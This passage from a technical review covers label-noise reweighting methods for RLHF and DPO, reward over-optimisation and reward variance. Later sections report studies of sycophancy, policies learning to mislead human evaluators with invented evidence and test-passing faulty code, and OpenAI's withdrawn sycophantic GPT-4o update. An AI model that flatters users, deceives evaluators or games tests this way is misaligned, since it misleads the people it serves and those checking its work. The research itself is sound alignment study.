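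To adjust the weighting network, the method needs a substitute for a trusted set, which it builds in four steps:

1. Translate some training prompts into Chinese and back into English, leaving the answers unchanged. The study question might come back as "How can I prepare for an exam effectively?"
2. Take a trial training step with the current weights, and use the resulting policy to judge each pair under the original prompt.
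3. Keep the pairs for which σ(u) is at least 0.6 or at most 0.4, and treat the policy's preference as the label.
4. Measure how well the policy reproduces those labels under the translated prompts.

Training pairs gain weight if learning from them makes the policy's judgements more consistent across the two wordings. This is the same one-step rule used with trusted sets, except that the target is consistency. To avoid calculating a gradient for every pair, Qu and colleagues shift the policy's parameters slightly in both directions along the gradient of the consistency loss and measure how much each pair's loss changes.

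Consistency is weak evidence of correctness. A policy that always preferred the longer answer would always pass the test, and one that had learned to prefer confident wrong answers would probably prefer them under both wordings. Qu and colleagues checked the signal using a policy trained on the original labels, before reversing any. At the 0.6 threshold, its preferences matched those labels on 82.7% of the selected summary pairs and 75.6% of the selected HH-RLHF pairs. Translation left the preferred answer unchanged in 94.1% and 97.2% of cases, respectively. The check doesn't cover a policy trained with 40% of labels reversed, which would presumably supply worse labels.

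The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, with 20, 30 or 40% of the training labels randomly reversed. GPT-5.1 compared each policy's responses with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, seeing the two responses in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. The table gives the share of outright wins over DPO. Dr.DPO is an earlier method that weights whole pairs. "Clean set" means the same weighting network guided by 256 or 512 checked pairs.

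| Data and share reversed | Robust DPO | Dr.DPO | Fixed weight σ(u) | Clean set | PACMR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 45.4% | 55.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% | 61.6% |
| Summaries, 30% | 53.6% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 61.9% | 61.1% |
| Summaries, 40% | 52.4% | 49.6% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 61.1% |
| HH-RLHF, 20% | 44.5% | 60.5% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 65.1% |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 49.9% | 60.6% | 63.9% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
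| HH-RLHF, 40% | 41.4% | 39.9% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 40.6% |

Because of the ties, a method can win fewer than 50% of comparisons and still clearly beat its opponent. In the last row, for example, PACMR-DPO won 40.6% and lost 16.6%. Robust DPO was given the exact error rate, which developers wouldn't normally know, but still had fewer wins than PACMR-DPO in every row except the last.

The fixed weight did nearly as well as the learned one in half the rows, so much of the gain comes from relying on the policy instead of the label when the two strongly disagree. Learning the weights helped most on summaries with 40% noise and on HH-RLHF with 30% noise. With 800 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and Qu and colleagues report only one training run per setting.

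The learned weights separate wrong labels from right ones, though less well as noise increases. On summaries with 20% noise, the average weight was 0.72 for unreversed pairs and 0.33 for reversed ones. On HH-RLHF with 40% noise, the averages were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.50, yet the policy still beat DPO. Something other than this separation may have contributed to the result.

### Weighting individual tokens

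*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights parts of an answer separately, because a rejected answer can contain correct reasoning and a preferred one can contain an error. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so u is also a sum. PORT lines up the two answers token by token, pads the shorter one, and gives each position its own weight.

Reversing a label changes a pair's force from 1 − σ(u) to −σ(u), a difference of exactly 1 whatever u is. The expected damage from noise therefore depends on the chance of a reversal, η, and on how strongly the tokens affect the model's parameters. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on this damage, add a penalty for distorting the data, and find that the best weight for a position is proportional to

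e^(−λη‖∇δ‖)

where δ is that position's log-ratio in u, ‖∇δ‖ is the size of its gradient, and λ sets how strongly to reweight.

Nobody knows η for a real pair, and calculating a gradient for every token is expensive, so PORT uses token probabilities as a proxy. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability that the policy gives them. If F₊ and F₋ are the percentile ranks, from 0 to 1, of the tokens at one position in the preferred and rejected answers, the weight is

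1.5 × e^(−0.3(F₋ − F₊))

A token position gets less weight when the policy ranks the rejected token as more likely than the preferred one. Across 8,752 tokens, the gap between the two tokens' ranks had a correlation of 0.45 with the size of the noise-weighted gradient, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

PORT aligns the two answers by position, which is crude. In the paper's example, one answer says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the other says Sydney. The identical opening words cancel and the two city names line up, but after that PORT compares unrelated words that happen to share a position.

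### When can reweighting help?

Zhu and colleagues also show that slight reweighting brings the expected gradient closer to the clean one if, roughly, labels are wrong more often than the policy's confidence implies. They apply this condition to two kinds of noise.

In the first case, annotators make more mistakes when the two answers have similar true rewards. They choose the better answer with probability σ(α × true reward difference), so a smaller α means noisier labels. For a true difference of 2 points, 12% of labels are wrong when α is 1 and 27% when α is 0.5. If the policy's implicit rewards match the true ones, the condition holds when α is below 1. At α = 1, the two terms cancel and reweighting offers no benefit. The labels then follow the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO assumes, so ordinary DPO already handles this amount of disagreement correctly.

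The second kind of noise reverses every label with the same probability ε. In this case, the condition holds when ε exceeds the average probability the policy gives to the wrong order. That average is 0.5 at the start of training, so the condition fails for any ε below 0.5, and reducing a pair's weight removes more useful signal than noise. The condition can hold later, once the policy favors the right order strongly enough. With 30% noise, for example, the policy would need to give the right order an average probability above 70%. PORT nevertheless applies its weights from the first step.

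The proof doesn't fully cover the method used in practice. It assumes that swapping the two answers leaves the weight unchanged, but swapping them reverses PORT's rank gap.

On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated feedback, Zhu and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels and scored the resulting Llama-2-7B policies with a gold reward model. DPO scored 2.66, robust DPO 3.30 and PORT 3.82, with the starting policy at 0. SamS, which selects the pairs to use in each batch, scored 3.68. The 0.14 gap between SamS and PORT is smaller than PORT's standard deviation of 0.23 across three runs.

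They also trained policies on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and used a classifier to count how many of each policy's answers to 100 risky prompts were safe.

| Noise | DPO | Robust DPO | Dr.DPO | SamS | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, uniform | 45 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 56 |
| 30%, uniform | 42 | 49 | 50 | 53 | 55 |
| 40%, uniform | 38 | 44 | 48 | 46 | 53 |
| 40%, more errors on close pairs | 38 | 40 | 44 | 43 | 49 |

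PORT beat the best of nine other methods by two to five answers, but the classifier is an imperfect measure. The PORT policy gave a rambling answer about Mother's Day when asked how to take a sister for a walk by the river and push her in, and the classifier counted that answer as harmless.

### Final scores and distance from the starting policy

The two 2026 papers have conflicting results on conservative DPO, which smooths labels. In Zhu and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF data with 30% noise, it gave six more safe answers per 100 than ordinary DPO. In Qu and colleagues' test, it won 14% of comparisons with DPO and lost 35%.

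This could be because some policies moved further than others. For a clean preference of 90%, the best u is 2.20 with clean labels, 0.66 with 30% noise, and 0.26 with both the noise and smoothing. Smoothing therefore keeps the policy much closer to its starting point, which helps if DPO has moved the policy too far and hurts if it hasn't moved it far enough.

PORT's weights also change how far the policy moves. With the chosen settings, the weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so every token counts for more than it would in ordinary DPO. A uniform weight of 1.5 would be the same as raising β from 0.1 to 0.15, which makes the target log-ratios a third smaller. Zhu and colleagues don't report a test with uniform weights, so some of PORT's advantage could come from a stronger pull towards the starting policy.

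Measuring performance against KL divergence would help separate these effects, but only Rafailov and colleagues do this, and they neither add label noise nor weight the data. Both 2026 papers set β to 0.1 for their DPO-based methods and report only final scores. A method could score well in such a comparison just by slowing the policy's movement away from the reference model, even if it gave right and wrong labels the same weight.

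## Do the gains last when a language model is trained on the adjusted reward?

Researchers have mostly tested data-adjusting methods on held-out preference pairs. Some have also trained a policy with the resulting reward model, and these policies usually beat ones trained with an ordinary reward model. But researchers mostly compare the policies at the end of training, so the results don't show whether the adjustment reduced over-optimisation or only changed how far the policy had moved from its starting point by then.

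### What a direct test requires

To test directly whether flipping suspicious labels reduces over-optimisation, a developer can train two reward models that differ only in the flipped labels. Both start from the same language model and train on the same pairs for the same number of passes. The developer then trains a policy against each reward model, saves it at regular intervals, and plots each saved version's gold reward against its KL divergence from the starting policy. If flipping helps, the gold reward should peak higher or start to fall later.

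Plotting gold reward against training steps isn't enough to compare two policies, because they can reach different KL divergences in the same number of steps. In the earlier example of the reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward is 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20 and 1.40 at 60. If one policy has reached 20 and the other 60, the first looks better by 0.39 points even though both are on the same curve. The second policy would have had the same gold reward as the first if its training had stopped at a KL divergence of 20.

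One run per method isn't enough either, because Khalaf and colleagues' results varied so much between proxies that differed only in random seed.

The judge used to evaluate the trained policy should have had no part in setting the weights. If GPT-4 labels the trusted set, the weights will favour pairs whose labels agree with GPT-4's, and the resulting policy will tend to score well when GPT-4 judges it, whether or not people prefer its answers.

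Label smoothing using adaptive margin (LSAM) also takes extra computation, because it requires training ten reward models before the final one. A developer who has trained ten could instead use them as an ensemble, which reduced over-optimisation in the experiments of Coste and colleagues without any change to the data. A comparison between LSAM and such an ensemble would therefore be useful, but Wang and colleagues compared LSAM only with a policy trained on a single ordinary reward model and with the supervised fine-tuned model.

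### The policy results

| Source | Preference data | Policy training | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries | PPO | GPT-4 Turbo | 69 wins to 7 on harmlessness and 24 to 16 on helpfulness, against ordinary RLHF |
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* | HH-RLHF | PPO without a KL penalty | GPT-4 Turbo | Steadier KL divergence with corrected labels |
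| *Two Minds Better Than One* | HH-RLHF | PPO with a KL penalty | GPT-4o | 44% wins to 14% on helpfulness against the starting model, compared with 32% to 25% for ordinary RLHF |
| Zhang and colleagues (DORM) | Five datasets | DPO on pairs that the reward model labelled | Another reward model | 61.2% win rate against unweighted training |

Driss and colleagues, whose October 2026 work is the most detailed on weighting individual examples, evaluated their weights by held-out loss and chatbot rankings. Those results can't establish how the weights would affect a policy trained on the adjusted reward.

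### Large gains on harmlessness, small ones on helpfulness

Wang and colleagues tested four adjusted reward models on 100 prompts of each kind. The table gives wins and losses against ordinary RLHF, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Adjustment | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Flipped labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
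| Flipped labels and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| LSAM | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

The harmlessness result is too lopsided to be due to chance in which prompts were sampled. It depends on correcting labels, since a margin alone produced mostly ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that the noise in HH-RLHF may be concentrated in its harmful prompts. That fits the reversed instructions Anthropic gave its workers for harmlessness data.

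On helpfulness, a margin alone and flipping alone both tied exactly. LSAM's 24 wins to 16 losses are weak evidence of an improvement, because 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. Confirming a lead of that size at three standard errors would take roughly 550 prompts. Wang and colleagues think learning to be harmless may conflict with learning to be helpful.

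The harmlessness prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming data and were deliberately aggressive. A policy that refuses anything that sounds hostile would do well on them, so the result doesn't show how the trained policy handles harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The pattern was reversed for summaries of Reddit posts, where flipping labels barely helped but adding a margin helped a lot. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the cleaner labels in that dataset.

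On MT-Bench, a general chatbot test that scores answers out of ten, ordinary RLHF got 5.82 and LSAM 6.32. On Arena-Hard, another general chatbot test, LSAM scored 55.3 against a baseline set at 50. But its Arena-Hard answers averaged 386 tokens, 14% more than the 338 for ordinary RLHF, and model judges can favour longer answers. The other methods also ranked differently on the two tests. Flipping with a margin came second on MT-Bench, at 6.27, but last of the four methods on Arena-Hard, at 52.0.

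A final win rate measures each policy at only one point on its curve, which is probably a larger weakness of these results than the choice of judge. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 91% of comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other on 93%. Wang and colleagues concede that, without clean preference data and recognised tests, many of their evaluations may not be stringent.

### Steadier training without a KL penalty

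Removing the KL penalty exposes differences between reward models that the penalty might hide. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports PPO runs without the penalty for an ordinary reward model and four adjusted ones. Late in training, the KL divergence rose rapidly and erratically with the ordinary model and the one adjusted only by adding a margin, but linearly with the three that corrected or softened suspicious labels. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's text is, stayed fairly steady with those three and fluctuated with the other two.

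If wrong labels caused the instability, we would expect this split, because a margin can't reverse a wrong label. The split is the best sign that correcting the data affects the course of training as well as its end. But the curves only show how far the policy moved, so they can't establish whether its answers improved along the way. The proxy scores can't establish this either, because each reward model has its own scale.

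GPT-4 Turbo again judged the final comparison, and the gains were large on harmlessness and smaller on helpfulness. Part of that advantage could come from judging the ordinary policy after its KL divergence had surged. If so, a KL penalty or stopping training earlier might have produced that part of the gain without changing the data.

### Collaborative training

*Two Minds Better Than One* includes gold-reward curves, but none for its own method. The curves compare two 3-billion-parameter proxy reward models, one trained on labels without added noise and the other on labels of which 30% were randomly reversed. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project supplied the gold reward during PPO. The gold reward kept improving with the cleaner proxy but declined late in training with the noisy one, where the policy also moved further from its starting point. Win rates on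 helpfulness prompts were 74.3% with the cleaner proxy and 48.7% with the noisy one.

That difference is roughly what a perfect filter could recover at 30% random noise. A third curve, for a reward model trained collaboratively on the same noisy labels, would show how much the real filter recovers. The curves would also need to be plotted against KL divergence, because the noisy policy's greater divergence could explain part of its decline.

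The evidence for the method itself comes from final comparisons with the supervised fine-tuned model. The reward models learned from HH-RLHF without added noise, and GPT-4o compared the answers to 300 prompts. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, next to each reward model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs. The ROPO method uses a loss that limits the influence of uncertain pairs.

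| Reward model | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.1% | +7 | +19 | +4 |
| Label smoothing | 68.6% | +5 | +36 | +19 |
| Known-rate correction | 69.2% | +25 | +29 | +16 |
| ROPO | 69.3% | +25 | +24 | +29 |
| Collaborative | 72.4% | +30 | +39 | +39 |

If each task had 300 prompts, each of these figures has a standard error of about 4 points. The collaborative model's lead of 20 to 35 points over the standard model is therefore much larger than chance in the choice of prompts would likely produce, but its lead of 3 to 10 points over the best alternative in each column may be due to chance.

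The researchers applied the same mutual filtering to DPO, with two policies selecting pairs for each other, and varied the amount of noise. The table gives the win and loss percentages against ordinary DPO.

| Labels reversed | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34–28 | 45–26 |
| 20% | 38–21 | 46–25 |
| 40% | 51–14 | 61–9 |

The Arena-Hard lead grows from 6 points to 37 as the noise increases. On Reddit summaries without added noise, filtering had no visible benefit. Its lead over the supervised model was 35 points, compared with 37 for ordinary DPO. With 40% of labels reversed, filtering led the supervised model by 22 points, while ordinary DPO trailed it by 7. Random reversals are the kind of error this filter handles best, so the first row is a better guide to its value on real data than the last.

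These DPO experiments also give a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. Each run produces two policies, whose reported leads over the supervised model differ by 2 to 6 points, depending on the task and noise level. Separate runs could easily differ more, because the two policies selected each other's training data. Filtering's 4-point lead over ordinary DPO on helpfulness without added noise is within this 2-to-6-point range.

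### Reward models as labellers

DORM's 61.2% win rate comes from a different kind of experiment, which compared policies trained using several reward models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 20,000 UltraFeedback examples, used each reward model to label another 40,000, and trained a policy on each set of labels with two passes of DPO.

| Reward model compared with DORM | RewardBench score | DORM's win rate |
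|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 85.3% | 61.2% |
| Initial weights only | 86.4% | 58.4% |
| Trusted set only | 89.1% | 56.9% |
| URM | 89.9% | 54.9% |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2% | 54.1% |
| ArmoRM | 90.4% | 53.2% |

DORM scored 90.2% or 90.5%, depending on the comparison. With 4,000 test examples, the standard error of each win rate would be below one point, so even the smallest lead is probably not due to the choice of prompts. It could still be due to differences between training runs.

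The judge was another reward model, trained to compare two answers. It is independent of DORM's weighting but less accurate than DORM and four of the six alternatives. On RewardBench, it scored 87.1% overall and 65.8% on difficult chat questions, where DORM scored 83.4%. It could therefore miss some of the most important improvements, or score the policy's answers higher for traits that don't make them better.

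The experiment also provides little evidence about over-optimisation of the learned reward. The reward model labels a fixed collection of answers once and is not used again, so the policy never gets feedback on new answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO can over-optimise in its own way, but testing DORM's scores as a reward would require reinforcement learning or best-of-N.

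### Replications and null results

The first three sources in the policy table come largely from the same group at Fudan University and share several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In each case, the people who proposed the method also chose the baselines, settings and tests.

Other groups have mostly tested simpler related methods, such as uniform label smoothing, which helped in some experiments by Yang, Zhu, Qu and their colleagues and did harm in others. These results are a reason not to expect the same gain from LSAM, collaborative training or DORM in every setting, although none of the experiments replicated those methods.

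The original papers also contain null results. Helpfulness did not improve with label flipping in Wang and colleagues' tests, or with label smoothing in *Two Minds Better Than One*. Both methods improved harmlessness considerably. An average over tasks would hide this difference, and a developer whose data contain few harmful prompts might see no benefit.

### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

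DORM's results suggest that a reward model's accuracy does predict win rates. In the table of win rates, DORM's lead is always smaller against a more accurate rival reward model. Accuracy should predict the result well in that experiment, because the reward model was used only to pick the better of two existing answers, which is what accuracy measures.

Reward-model accuracy is less closely related to policy quality when the policy trains on the scores. In the collaborative experiments, ranking the reward models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by their policies' average lead over the three tasks, but the order changes within a single task. The known-rate correction was 0.6 points more accurate than label smoothing, and its policy was 20 points better on helpfulness but 7 points worse on harmlessness.

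Other results are harder to explain if a reward model's accuracy predicts how good the trained policy will be. Wang and colleagues chose their reward models for policy training after one pass through the data. The models' accuracy then differed by at most a few points, yet the policies differed by 69 wins to 7 on harmlessness. Lin and colleagues' data filter left accuracy about the same, but the policies improved. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, the more accurate kind of judge usually produced the lower peak.

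One reason is that accuracy is averaged over pairs, while optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting policy's answers is bad but scores higher than all the others. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-1,000 sampling, however, returns one of these answers 63% of the time.

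Guarantees about the reward model's loss have the same gap. Pan and colleagues argue that policy optimisation amplifies errors the reward model learned from noisy ratings. But their theorem for SelectiveRM limits only the average loss on the rated answers that the method keeps, not the error on answers that the policy starts to write later.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

The effect of an error depends on which answer it concerns and how often the policy writes that answer. For example, suppose the question about studying for a test has four possible replies: an excellent plan, a decent paragraph of advice, a poor tip, and "That's a tough one." Their true rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the starting policy writes them 1%, 49%, 25% and 25% of the time, so its average true reward is 0.45.

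Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β), as in the derivation of DPO. The table shows what happens at β = 0.1 with accurate scores and with three different errors.

| Scores | Plan | Advice | Tip | "That's a tough one." | Pairs in the right order | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
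| Accurate | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Harmful error | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 5 of 6 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Harmless error | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Helpful error | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 of 6 | 0.99 | 4.46 |

All three faulty reward models have the same accuracy. The harmful error overrates a useless reply that the policy already produces often, so that reply still makes up 21% of the output. The harmless error confuses two replies that the policy stops producing anyway. The helpful error underrates the decent advice. With accurate scores, that advice makes up 87% of the output because it started out 49 times as common as the excellent plan. When the advice is no longer rewarded, the policy shifts to the plan instead.

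In the last row, the error appears to help because the policy has a higher KL divergence. Lowering β to 0.025 lets the policy with accurate scores reach the same KL divergence, and its true reward is then 0.997, slightly higher than with the error. In general, no policy at a given KL divergence has a higher true reward than the one produced by optimizing the true reward. Errors can help only by making the policy move further or faster at fixed settings, so the apparent benefit disappears on a plot of gold reward against KL divergence.

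The example suggests that which wrong labels a filter removes matters more than how many. A filter that fixes a thousand misranked pairs of bad answers may raise the reward model's accuracy but leave the policy unchanged. Stopping the reward model from overrating a common bad reply can matter much more, even if it adds little to accuracy.

### Reward variance

Speed still matters, because developers train for a limited number of steps. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for every answer, and training follows the gradient of the average reward without a KL penalty. The proxy reward then rises at the rate

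Σ π(y)² (r(y) − r̄)²

where π(y) is the probability of answer y and r̄ is the average reward. Each π(y) is at most 1, so this rate can't exceed Σ π(y)(r(y) − r̄)², the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers. If the policy mostly writes answers with nearly equal scores, training is slow even if those scores rank every answer correctly.

Suppose the policy now writes the decent advice 99% of the time and the excellent plan 1% of the time. With accurate scores of 0.8 and 1, the reward variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2², or about 0.0004. With the helpful error, which scores the advice at 0.1, the variance is about 0.008, roughly twenty times as large.

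Razin and colleagues (2025) prove for language models, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, that low reward variance makes the training objective nearly flat, however accurate the reward model is. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore improve a policy more slowly than a less accurate one with higher variance. The variance also depends on the policy's answers, so a reward model that works well for one language model can be a poor choice for another. No fixed test set can capture this, because its pairs are the same for every policy.

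Adjusting the data changes the variance of the reward as well as its accuracy. A uniform soft label pulls every score difference towards the same value, while a margin stretches the differences between answers that annotators clearly distinguish. If an adjustment shrank all differences from 3 points to 0.85, the variance would fall to about a twelfth and the ranking would stay the same. With the same KL coefficient, the policy would then move less during training. A reader comparing only final scores could mistake the effect of this smaller movement for that of a cleaner reward.

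Variance can also shrink during training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that, as the policy changes, the reward model becomes less able to tell apart different answers to the same prompt. Its remedy, MetaRM, alters how the reward model learns from the existing preference pairs:

1. Sample several answers per prompt from the current policy.
2. Shift the reward model's parameters slightly in the direction that spreads out the scores of those answers.
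3. Calculate the gradient of the ordinary preference loss at the shifted parameters.
4. Apply that gradient to the original parameters.

MetaRM is designed to make the reward model learn most from the preference pairs that also help it distinguish between the policy's current answers. This resembles the one-step weighting rule, except that it favors pairs that widen the spread of scores on those answers instead of pairs that lower the loss on a trusted set. The paper reports that policies kept improving for three to four rounds on dialogue and summaries. However, a wider spread isn't necessarily more accurate. The reward model could widen it just as well by scoring answers on length, and MetaRM uses no new human labels that would reveal the mistake.

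### Choosing settings by held-out accuracy

Most data-adjusting methods have a setting that developers must choose, such as the share of pairs to keep, the number of labels to flip or the number of weight updates. The easiest way to choose it is to compare held-out accuracy. DORM's results suggest that this is reasonable if the reward model will only label existing pairs. If the reward model will guide reinforcement learning, differences of a point or two are weak evidence of which setting will produce the better policy. A large drop in accuracy is a warning in either case. If the held-out labels share the training labels' mistakes, the setting that preserves those mistakes may even score highest.

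Another problem with held-out loss is that it depends on how well the reward model's confidence matches its accuracy, as well as on which answers it prefers. A developer who selects a reward model by loss may end up with one that prefers the same answers but gives smaller score differences and so changes the policy less.

Developers can use best-of-N sampling as an inexpensive check on candidate reward models before training any policy. The developer draws a thousand answers to each of 300 prompts once and scores them with every candidate. An independent judge then rates only each candidate's highest-scoring answer among the first 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With five candidates, that takes at most 6,000 ratings. If the judge's ratings for a candidate fall between 100 and 1,000 draws, that candidate is already over-optimising at a KL divergence below 6. A candidate that passes may still over-optimise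 during reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further. The developer therefore still needs to compare the remaining candidates in short policy runs at equal KL divergence before choosing one.

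## Which gaps between the proxy and the goal can weighting not close?

Each data weight depends on some signal of quality, and if that signal comes from the annotators, it can't be used to detect mistakes that most of them make. Similarly, an independent judge can expose an over-optimised reward model only if the judge doesn't make the same mistakes as the model.

### Mistakes that most annotators share

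Suppose five annotators label each of 1,000 pairs. In 100 pairs, one answer is wrong but confident and the other is correct but hesitant, and each annotator has a 90% chance of choosing the wrong one. The other 900 are difficult comparisons, which each annotator judges honestly and gets right 60% of the time. The developer uses the majority vote as the label and keeps only the pairs on which at least four annotators agree.

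| | Confident wrong answers | Difficult comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong labels before filtering | 99 | 286 |
| Pairs kept | 92 | 382 |
| Wrong labels kept | 92 | 78 |

The filter removes almost three-quarters of the honest mistakes but only 7% of the shared ones. The overall error rate falls only from 38% to 36%, while shared mistakes rise from a quarter of all errors to more than half. A smooth weight has a similar effect. If the weight equals the majority's expected lead, the confident wrong answers get a weight of 0.8 and the difficult comparisons get 0.2.

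*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could also produce a shared bias. For example, annotators under prolonged strain might start to favour answers that offer strong emotional validation. Suppose they choose such answers 40% of the time when rested and 70% when strained. If a third of the labels come from strained annotators, the recorded preference is 50%, and the reward model no longer learns that rested annotators prefer the other answer. This bias is still a hypothesis, and the paper notes that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not preference ranking.

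There is better evidence for a bias towards sycophancy, which means endorsing what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a reward model with unlimited preference data, which removes random noise. They compare answers that agree with a user's false belief with answers that correct it. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average score advantage of the agreeing answers equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer them. When that average is positive, mild optimisation makes the policy agree more often.

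Annotators can prefer agreeing answers most of the time while the average log-odds in favour of agreement are negative. For example, if they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in each of nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is −0.09. Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average, so a few very highly rated agreeing answers can increase sycophancy even when the average is negative.

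Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

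They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers. With a KL coefficient of β, the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level is

β log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(score/β) over the starting policy's agreeing and correcting answers. If every agreeing answer scores 1.5 and every correcting answer scores 1, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the difference. The method needs a program that detects agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors. They didn't test the penalty in training.

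Changing who labels the answers might reduce the bias at its source. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having prompt writers judge the answers produces more sycophancy, because people who hold a misconception will favour answers that share it. The largest tests of example weights used data from Arena, whose visitors vote on answers to their own prompts.

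### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes people more likely to approve wrong answers. In one task, a policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

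Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
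| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

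The reward for programs correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness correlated at only 0.49 with those verdicts. A proxy can therefore match human judgement about as well as people match each other and still reward wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, the policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

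However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts re-examination of the code, found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens but were cut to fewer than 500 for training. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

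The re-examination repeated the experiment that used Arena votes, with a newer language model, the full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When the researchers kept the newer model but removed the text that had been missing originally, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the other two experiments. About a third of the programming problems exceeded the policy's input limit, so the programming result is also uncertain.

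The corrected experiment suggests that training on human preferences can improve accuracy when the policy and the reward model are given the information they need. No set of data weights could have fixed the original experiment, because a reward model can't learn which answer a passage supports if the passage isn't in its input. The same problem arises when annotators have too little time or expertise to check an answer, since their labels then contain little information about whether it is correct.

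### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. OpenAI believes that together these weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed.

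*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that a small change in the balance between rewards can have a large effect on the optimal policy when two kinds of answer have similar scores. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.00 and a flattering one 0.95, and user feedback adds 0.10 to the flattering one. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer switches from honesty to flattery. Regularisation makes the change gradual. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and both answers equally likely before training, the share of honest answers falls from 62% to 38%.

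OpenAI's usual tests looked good before the launch, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the company's pre-release tests checked for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users. Those users' ratings could not expose the problem, because it came from rewarding users' approval.

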